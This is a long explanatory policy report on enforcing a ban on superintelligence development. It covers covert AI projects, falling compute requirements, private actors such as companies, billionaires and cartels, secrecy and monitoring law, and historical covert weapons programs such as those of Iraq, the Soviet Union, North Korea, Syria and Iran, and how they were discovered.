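The Soviet scientists had often lost most of their income, so a modest salary could sway them. AI researchers would have better alternatives, and a covert project could offer them far more. A group of rich countries could afford to pay 5,000 researchers $1 million each, or $5 billion in total, every year. Money would be less likely to sway people who wanted to build superintelligence out of conviction, or whose government had ordered the work.

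### When AI systems do the research

All these measures depend on a covert project needing people. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans were still important in AI research, but he expected that to change substantially within several years. Once AI systems can do the work, a project will mainly need chips and a copy of a capable model.

By the rule of thumb used earlier, an H100 running a model with 40 billion active parameters could generate about 5,000 tokens a second. If each copy of the model wrote 50 tokens a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run 1,600 copies. Memory limits would reduce that number, the copies might be poor researchers, and their experiments would also need chips. Still, such a project might have only a handful of human staff who could inform on it, and it would not have to recruit famous scientists whose absence from a university might be noticed.

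How much this would speed up research depends on whether ideas or experiments are the main bottleneck. If experiments are the bottleneck, 1,600 tireless researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Scher notes that the public evidence is inconclusive.

The regime could respond by screening what people ask models to do, allowing monitored chips to run only approved models, or limiting the amount of computer code in training data so that new models are worse at research. Watching software raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But a user may disguise a request, and nobody can yet reliably measure the upper limit of a model's abilities. None of these measures would affect a stolen or openly published model running on hidden chips, so Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem.

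### Secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act

The best-known attempt to control dangerous ideas was in nuclear physics. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists led by Leo Szilard began to withhold their results before the American government required it. One unpublished paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurements incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The American paper might have corrected their mistake if they had seen it.

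The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made such secrecy a legal requirement. It restricted all data on making atomic weapons or producing their fuel unless a government commission released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. The MIRI draft would give its technical body similar power to decide which AI research to restrict.

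Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicized reports that any other group does. Secrecy may have helped limit their spread, but a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce. If a training method worked on a few dozen ordinary AI chips, people who learned it would face no comparable physical barrier. Much of the basic knowledge about AI is also already public, so a new law could restrict only what researchers discover next.

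Such a law might not survive in US courts. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published related material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional. To block a publication in advance, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think this would be harder to prove for AI than for the hydrogen bomb, because no AI system has yet shown comparable destructive power.

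### Restricting research or publishing it

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead have developers publish all their research. Outside experts could then check companies' safety claims, and governments could see dangerous work early and ban it. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep to themselves. If a company's model performed better than its published methods could explain, inspectors would have reason to suspect hidden research.

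However, a covert project could read the same papers and publish nothing in return. Plan A accepts this risk and acknowledges that nobody could take back a breakthrough once it was public. MIRI sees that as a reason to stop the research, because one very efficient method could make chip controls permanently ineffective.

Plan A would steer progress toward larger computers and advances that are difficult to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that help only at large scale. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A concludes that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace. Supporters also argue that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a breakthrough, the two states most capable of running secret projects would have it, and the public could not judge the danger.

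They can also argue that secrecy would probably fail. Scher admits that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect, and that company security would be unlikely to stop a well-resourced state. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the strict security at Los Alamos, the main laboratory of the Manhattan Project. Staff lived on site, could not freely contact the outside world and could discuss their work only with close colleagues, but Soviet spies still obtained the design of the bomb.

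A further problem with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) approach is that a regime that stopped all research would gradually lose track of what a covert project might achieve. One proposal is to run a supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a covert one might have, to see how far it could get. A MIRI researcher is undecided about this proposal. The shadow project could be a useful test, or it could produce the system that the ban was supposed to prevent.

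The two sides are partly worried about different things. Suppose a covert project has 30,000 H100s, legal developers have 2 million, and someone publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training. The legal developers still have 67 times as much computing power, and Plan A depends on that ratio. But the covert project can now train a model that would previously have taken 60,000 H100s, which matters more than the ratio under a ban that cannot tolerate even one success. Publishing such methods therefore makes little sense for a regime that relies on keeping outsiders below a fixed level of capability. It is easier to defend where legal developers keep advancing and the important new methods need a lot of hardware. Barnett's data suggest that many past methods did not, although the hardware requirement has been rising.

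### Privacy, free movement and open science

Monitoring would affect many innocent people. Suppose investigators gave polygraph tests to 5,000 researchers, ten of whom worked on a covert project. If the test caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag eight violators and about 250 innocent people. Investigators would then have to look into the private lives of everyone flagged. Real tests may do worse, since scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

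People also carry knowledge with them when they move. A government that wanted to contain a method might stop researchers from emigrating, joining a foreign company or working with foreign colleagues. American export law already requires a license to share some technologies with foreigners, even inside the United States. AI Frontiers reports that, by one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Restrictions based on nationality would therefore affect a large part of the field.

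Scher and colleagues warn that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but they consider uncontrolled development of superintelligence a greater threat to freedom. They suggest international oversight, narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards against misuse.

The MIRI draft would restrict open science even for people who never intended to break the rules. Each member would have to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A student who happened to find a much cheaper way to train a general-purpose model would have to report it to the government and could not publish it, teach it or develop it further.

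## How falling costs bring in companies, wealthy individuals and criminal groups

Governments are the most likely owners of a large covert project, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so more people can attain it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. Large investors benefit from the same efficiency gains and reach each new capability first, so big companies would become a concern for a regime before criminals did.

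Leading models are still very expensive to train. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 1e26 FLOP, and their compute has grown about fivefold a year. A run of 5e26 FLOP is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a leading model of 2026. By the conversion used earlier, it would take 40,000 H100s a year. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $700 million. A developer who wanted to finish in six months could buy 80,000 H100s at $30,000 each, spending $2.4 billion on chips alone.

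### Estimates of how fast the requirement falls

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so it fell roughly threefold each year. The estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out later gains from fine-tuning and reasoning training.

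Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a wider range of tests. They combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because each used one training recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

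MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across capability levels is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x. Its forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2x and 200x.

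### Why they differ

Much of the gap comes from what each study measures. MIRI's figure describes catching up, or reproducing a capability that another developer has already reached. Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and they know the goal is achievable. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while MIRI included them. A small covert project would mostly be catching up, so MIRI's measure is closer to what a regime needs to know.

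It is also the least stable of the three, with yearly factors ranging from about 2 to about 30,000 for individual capability levels. A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used for each answer. Both would make progress look faster than it was. The critic still forecast a fall of about 13x over the next year on MIRI's measure, and agreed that 3x was too low for catching up.

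Prices for using AI models point to a lower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and finds that the cost of running a model has fallen at close to the pre-training rate of about 3x a year, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* weighs most of this evidence and estimates about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. It suggests that better training data, including model-written text, may explain more of the gain than new algorithms do.

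The rate probably depends on the capability too, since old capabilities can become cheap quickly while the newest ones remain expensive. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. The compute needed for a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier, however, the amount of compute explained 80 to 90% of performance.

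### When a small cluster would be enough

A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, performs about 2e23 FLOP in a year, so a run of 5e26 FLOP is about 2,500 times too large for it. The time until the run fits is

years = ln(2,500) ÷ ln(yearly factor).

The table gives the result, along with the same calculation for 1,000 H100s and for a single RTX 4090 gaming card.

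| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 1,000 H100s suffice | Years until 16 H100s suffice | Years until one RTX 4090 suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| 6x | 2.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 16x | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 60x | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The run itself would take another year. The last column is mostly theoretical, because an RTX 4090 has only enough memory to train about 1.5 billion parameters in the usual way, compared with 80 billion for 16 H100s. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets the limit at a single consumer card, the point at which controls based on compute would probably become unworkable. *Introducing Plan A* sets it earlier, at academic-grade hardware. Once that is enough to train a dangerous model, Alexander argues, governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

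These figures assume that research continues at its present pace, which a ban would try to prevent. If Scher is right that losing the top 500 researchers would cut progress to a third of its speed, the wait for 16 H100s would grow from 7 years to 21 at the slowest rate in the table, and from under 2 years to nearly 6 at the fastest.

The calculation also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with old and new methods, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier design, grew as they used more compute. At small scales they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, whereas Ho and Besiroglu's estimate implies 22,000-fold. According to Epoch AI, these results imply that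 efficiency improves 2.23x a year for training runs of 1e23 FLOP, which is about half the compute that 16 H100s can provide in a year. At that rate the wait would be nearly ten years. But the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, so the figure extrapolates to runs with 100,000 times more compute, and it leaves out post-training.

If new methods need large training runs to produce big gains, banning those runs would itself slow progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this with a review of past research, in which the biggest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. However, models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data can also help small projects.

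Finally, a copy of a 2026 model might not be dangerous enough. If a dangerous model needs 100 times more compute, the wait grows by about four years at 3x a year, but only about one year at 60x a year.

### Who could pay for a run, and who could hide it

| | Money | Chips | Skilled staff | Secrecy | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Ample | Already own them | Already employ them | Poor, with many employees and auditors | Profit, fear of rivals |
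| Wealthy individuals | A few could fund a leading run today | Must buy or rent | Must recruit | Good until they start buying and hiring | Conviction, power |
| Criminal and extremist groups | Varies widely | Must smuggle, steal or buy through fronts | Must recruit secretly or coerce | Practiced | Usually quick profit, rarely destruction |

### Companies with legal data centers

A large AI company is the only private actor that already has everything a leading run requires. At the end of 2025, Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents and could perform 5e26 FLOP with 0.8% of their capacity for a year, well below the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from audits of computing logs. Inspectors can also learn little from compute figures about what a company's secret methods can do. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, the most efficient tenth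 of models got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth. A company could therefore report a run of permitted size and produce a model far stronger than inspectors expected.

A company is less able to keep a secret training run hidden and has less motive to attempt one. Hundreds of employees might notice the run, and the company could not openly sell a model it was not allowed to build. It could still use the model internally or pass it off as a better version of an approved product.

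Companies have kept comparable secrets. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The fraud lasted for years, until researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads, and it cost the company more than $30 billion. An AI company would have to deceive inspectors who were looking for this kind of trick, but the potential reward would also be far greater.

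### Wealthy individuals

Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025, and only the richest of them could easily spend $2.4 billion on chips. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s costs about $30 million, plus roughly $1 million a year for electricity. The consultancy Henley & Partners estimated in 2024 that about 29,000 people were worth more than $100 million, enough to buy such a cluster. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, a cluster that size could handle the equivalent of today's leading training run about two years from now.

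Staff would be harder to find than money. Even for legal work, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. An individual would have to persuade a team of specialists to risk prison and disappear from their profession, while governments tracked where former researchers went. A sudden order for 1,000 chips from an unknown buyer would also attract more attention than the same order from a cloud company.

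A private owner has no shareholders or outside directors to satisfy, and may not care about profit. Someone who believed that superintelligence would cure aging might accept risks that no company board would. Such people are probably rare, but a ban lasting decades would have to stop all of them.

### Criminal suppliers and the Khan network

Covert developers could also buy what they need from suppliers who specialize in evading controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, built a supply network of this kind. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company. From about 1987 to 2003, he and a group of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

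Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from A.Q. Khan's network and reportedly paid around $100 million. The network had parts made in ordinary workshops, including one in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Western intelligence agencies eventually infiltrated it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later, before it had a working enrichment plant.

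A network selling smuggled chips and stolen training methods would have an easier job than A. Q. Khan's nuclear network did. It could deliver finished H100s, while Libya still had to assemble and run thousands of delicate centrifuges. But Khan could draw on a state laboratory's resources, and his known customers were governments. His case is better evidence that private traders can help a state cheat than that a private group could complete a project alone.

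### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to build weapons of mass destruction on its own. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, more in Russia, and assets that some estimates put as high as $1 billion. It recruited science graduates and spent about $30 million on a plant meant to make 70 tons of the nerve agent sarin, but produced only a few dozen kilograms. Its attempts at biological weapons failed. The group killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands.

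Money and educated members were not enough to make the group competent. Its chemists struggled with leaks and accidents, and its biologists apparently used a harmless strain of anthrax. An AI project might have fewer such problems, because a failed training run doesn't expose anyone to poison and the developers can see at once that it has failed. They could also start from published code and models.

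Police had good reason to suspect Aum well before the subway attack. Neighbors had complained of fumes, and in late 1994 investigators found traces of sarin by-products in soil near its compound. But the authorities moved cautiously, partly because Japanese law gave religious organizations strong protection, and didn't raid the compound until two days after the attack. A regime could make the same mistake with a private AI project if nobody had clear authority to search on partial evidence.

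### Could a drug cartel do it?

One critic of the MIRI draft argues that drug cartels would be natural customers for banned AI because they have plenty of money, an interest in unusual technology and long experience of surviving government attacks. The critic adds that a ban would leave many chips idle, which cartels could buy cheaply, and that a surprising number of AI researchers might join them if no legal project remained. A 2010 US government study estimated that Mexican drug organizations received $19 billion to $29 billion a year from the United States, so a large one could probably afford a frontier training run.

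A MIRI researcher calls this a non-trivial problem but disputes that there would be a glut of chips, because existing models would stay legal and owners would still have good uses for their chips. Governments would also crack down on smuggling, and few people know how to build a leading model. Social pressure would keep most of those people from working for cartels, and governments would try to prevent recruitment, as they do with terrorist groups.

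The reply is fairly convincing for a project that needs thousands of chips. Cartels also have little reason to spend years on research when their existing business is so profitable. But the argument about smuggling fails once an exempt cluster of 16 H100s, which would cost about $480,000, is enough. The only remaining obstacle would then be the shortage of skilled people, and cartels can force people to work for them. Mexican groups have reportedly kidnapped engineers to help build private radio networks.

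Stealing a finished model would be easier than training one in secret. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the leading open models fill about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Illegal mining as hidden compute

Illegal cryptocurrency mining provides some evidence on how well authorities find small hidden computing sites. Malaysia's energy ministry reported in 2025 that miners had stolen about $1.1 billion worth of electricity since 2020, at 13,827 sites. That averages about $80,000 per site, enough to run about 70 H100s for a year at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The national utility was therefore finding sites roughly a hundred times smaller than the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect.

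It could do so because the miners did not pay for their power. A utility can compare the power it sends into a district with the power it bills there, and search where the difference is largest. An AI project with a legal connection and a plausible business would leave no such difference. Nobody knows how many miners escaped detection, and the losses continued for years despite frequent raids.

Physical signs also led police to a cryptocurrency mine near Birmingham, England, in 2021. They raided an industrial unit because its heavy wiring, ventilation ducts and unusual heat made them think it was a cannabis farm, and they found about 100 computers running on stolen electricity. Police looking for drugs or stolen power may also come across hidden AI chips, if they can recognize them.

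### Law, licensing and money

Each state has to turn the ban into domestic law for it to reach private actors. After the Khan network came to light, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not the state has joined the relevant treaties. A similar resolution on AI could make private development illegal almost everywhere, although some governments would lack the means or the will to enforce it.

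Fines alone would probably not deter a large company. Under the EU AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum is $3 billion, about the price of the hardware for one leading training run. Prison sentences for executives and the loss of a license to operate data centers would be harder to treat as a business expense.

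Licensing makes the seller of computing power responsible as well as the buyer. A state could allow only licensed firms to own large clusters, and require cloud companies to verify who their customers are and what they run. Cloud companies would need to share these records with a regulator, since a customer could otherwise split a training run among several of them.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* is a forum proposal named after anti-money-laundering rules, and its author calls the idea very raw. It would combine public information on shell companies, hardware purchases, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements. One unusual purchase may mean nothing, but a new company that buys generators, leases a warehouse and advertises for chip technicians deserves a closer look.

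Financial monitoring has a poor record. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money passing through the financial system. Barnett warns that such monitoring may miss smuggled chips, and that researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them. Monitoring also gets harder as the cost of the necessary chips falls, because a payment of $2.4 billion is hard to disguise, while $480,000 is an ordinary sum for a small business.

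A regime could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters, but a limit of one H100-equivalent would cover anyone with six or more RTX 4090s, including many small companies, university laboratories and hobbyists with no interest in superintelligence. Barnett also mentions capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make distributed training harder.

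## Weapons programs that escaped inspectors

Private groups have rarely managed a large secret weapons project, but governments have run several. Iraq and North Korea did so while international inspectors were working there. These cases are the best available evidence on how long a state can hide a forbidden project and what eventually exposes it.

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the rest of the fuel. NPT members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it.

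### Iraq before 1991

Iraqi officials told inspectors that they chose secret enrichment after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Drawing on their work as inspectors in Iraq, Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the country spent $5 billion to $10 billion on the effort over the next ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used this method for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned it, and intelligence agencies did not consider that anyone might revive it. Most of the parts were ordinary laboratory equipment that no export rule covered. Iraq ordered rough castings for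 the magnets' huge iron cores from Europe and finished them at home.

Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the IAEA visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year but saw little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq developed its first separators elsewhere in the complex. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection there, but it had never requested one in any country, and no NPT member had asked for one in Iraq.

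The Gulf War of 1991 exposed the program. An American plane diverted from another mission bombed a large building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any site. On their first visit, they found only stripped buildings, although Tarmiya had far more electrical equipment than it needed for its declared purpose of making transformers. A defector then described the separation project. On June 28, 1991, inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp and photographed about 100 trucks leaving with the missing equipment. Nine days later, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

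Iraq had only eight separators running by then, and they had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%. The full plant of 70 separators might have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

Iraq also planned a faster route to a bomb, using highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA checked regularly. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to divert this fuel just after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspecting a declared stock gives little protection if a violator can divert the material and prepare it for a weapon between two visits.

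### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and massively expanded its own program at the same time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under civilian cover.

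Estimates of the total staff run from 25,000 to more than 40,000, of whom FAS lists 9,000 as scientists. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, put spending at close to $1 billion a year, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate, so governments had to rely on their own intelligence about other countries' programs. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but couldn't prove it.

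The first defector from Biopreparat, an institute director named Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. He said the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The Guardian (2001) reports that his disclosures led American and British leaders to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

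The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate. In War on the Rocks, Daley attributes this to the overlap between weapons work and legitimate industry, and to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls.

### North Korea's plutonium and uranium

North Korea began building a small reactor at Yongbyon around 1980, and American satellites soon spotted it. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA verify its nuclear material until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier.

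Inspectors tested North Korea's plutonium declaration by taking samples from the equipment and waste. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several rounds of purification between 1989 and 1991. This proved the declaration false, but inspectors could not tell how much plutonium was missing. American estimates went as high as enough for one or two bombs. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants, with IAEA inspectors present to verify the freeze.

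During the freeze, North Korea obtained centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from the Khan network. American officials accused the North of secret enrichment in 2002, and it expelled the inspectors that December. It tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. Outsiders first saw an enrichment plant in 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American experts a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Nobody has published a reliable count of the program's staff. South Korean officials estimated in 2012 that the program had cost $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion.

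### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, in 2001 and had nearly finished it by 2007, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Its cost and workforce remain unknown. Inspectors could visit only declared sites, chiefly a small research reactor near Damascus. Commercial satellites photographed the building throughout its construction, but Syria had added wall and roof sections to hide its shape. Israeli intelligence identified the building as a reactor, reportedly from photographs taken inside, and Israel bombed it in September 2007.

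Syria cleared the ruins within seven weeks and allowed the IAEA one visit, in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli missiles, but their shape and distribution made that improbable. Syria also claimed that the site's pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but the pipes had not connected to that plant before the bombing. It had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral used in radiation-shielding concrete. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers said it was for filtering acid. After three years of investigation, the IAEA could conclude only that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

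Confirmation came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let inspectors excavate Al Kibar, where they uncovered a reactor's cooling system in August 2026. In July, it had told the IAEA about another site, which Syria had never declared. The Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, much of it in fuel rods. The total is about one and a half times the fuel load of the similar reactor at Yongbyon.

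*Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes an American research institute as saying that the project's full scope, including North Korea's role, is still unclear. Hindustan Times' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* reports that the IAEA has now identified the purpose of three related sites that it could not assess in 2011, including one meant for reprocessing.

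### Natanz and Fordow

Outsiders found Iran's two enrichment plants before either had begun enriching uranium. Iran started building the large plant at Natanz around 2000, and an exile group revealed it in August 2002. Iran built the smaller plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western intelligence agencies had watched the site for some time when the American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about it a few days earlier, presumably because it knew the plant had been discovered. Fordow began enriching uranium more than two years after the announcement.

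### How long the programs stayed hidden

The table counts from the start of the secret work to the year when outsiders recognized it. Several dates are approximate.

| Program | Started | Found | Years hidden | Main source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program after the convention | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Defector |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | War, then a defector and surprise inspections |
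| North Korea, undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Sampling |
| North Korea, enrichment | About 1998 | 2002 | 4 | Foreign intelligence |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Foreign intelligence |
| Syria, uranium stock | By 2007 | 2026 | About 19 | Change of government |
| Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Exile group |
| Iran, Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Foreign intelligence |

Routine inspectors made only one of these discoveries, North Korea's undeclared plutonium, and they were already inside the right building when they made it. Sampling also helped at Al Kibar, but only after someone else had found the site.

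People with inside knowledge mattered more. They exposed the Soviet program, explained the strange buildings in Iraq and probably supplied the information on Natanz. But the Soviet case also shows how rarely insiders talk. Roughly 30,000 people worked in the program for 16 years, or 480,000 person-years, before the first Biopreparat scientist defected. The 0.5% yearly chance per insider used in an earlier example is 2,400 times that rate. Many Soviet staff did not know the real purpose of their work, and few could travel, so a rate drawn from one defector in a closed society is a pessimistic guide, although a closed society is also where a covert AI project would be hardest to find.

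Satellites photographed nearly all the sites, but analysts could not tell from the images what they were. American analysts suspected that Tarmiya made centrifuges or missiles. Images were most useful when analysts already knew where to look because of a tip or an unusual movement of trucks.

Foreign intelligence found more sites than any other source, but agencies have tended to underestimate weapons programs. Research described by Good Authority, a political science website, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies had underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The false claims about Iraq in 2003 were a major exception. Agencies also did worse on larger and more complex programs, even though bigger programs have more buildings and people to notice.

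A hidden stockpile is harder to find than a working plant. The US National Academies think the surest way to find secret nuclear material is a leak by someone who knows about it, and that satellites and sensors would probably miss it. Syria's uranium is consistent with that view. AI chips in a locked warehouse would be at least as hard to detect, because they use no power until someone switches them on.

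### The programs that are missing from the list

A list of discovered programs leaves out any that nobody has found, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. Suppose many secret programs start at once and each has a 10% chance of discovery every year. The average program would stay hidden for ten years. But an analyst looking back after the first ten years would see only the 65% that had been discovered, and those would have stayed hidden for less than five years on average.

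South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before disclosing the program in 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons program since the 1970s, but they did not know how far it had gone.

No country has tested a nuclear bomb without first being suspected of developing one, which suggests that few complete nuclear programs have escaped notice. This reasoning is weaker for biological weapons, because a state can stockpile them without a visible test. It would be weaker still for an AI model that its owner used only in private.

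### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA changed its methods after Iraq. Its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections and use intelligence from member states, which Davis and Kay say its directors had refused to do. States also had to report a new nuclear facility when they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived.

The largest change was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that the board approved in 1997. The more than 140 states that have accepted it must describe everything connected with nuclear fuel, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if the building is on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country.

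*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the system with the Additional Protocol has had "zero known major failures". South Korea shows how the protocol can work. When it took effect there in 2004, the government had to make a fuller declaration and admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

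That record is encouraging, but Baker counts only a handful of known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear systems. States that want to cheat can also stay outside those systems. North Korea never accepted the Additional Protocol, and Syria did not have it in force while it built Al Kibar. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 but stopped in 2006, three years before the world learned of Fordow. Even with the protocol, the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

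### How a covert AI project compares

A nuclear project leaves physical traces that last. Uranium particles survived at Al Kibar after Syria had removed the ruins, and inspectors could tell from plutonium samples in North Korea when workers had purified the plutonium. Training a model leaves no residue in the building. Evidence may remain on storage drives, but the owner can destroy or remove them. AI hardware is also easier to move. Each of Iraq's magnets weighed more than 50 tons. A thousand H100s in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes, so a few trucks could carry them away before inspectors arrived.

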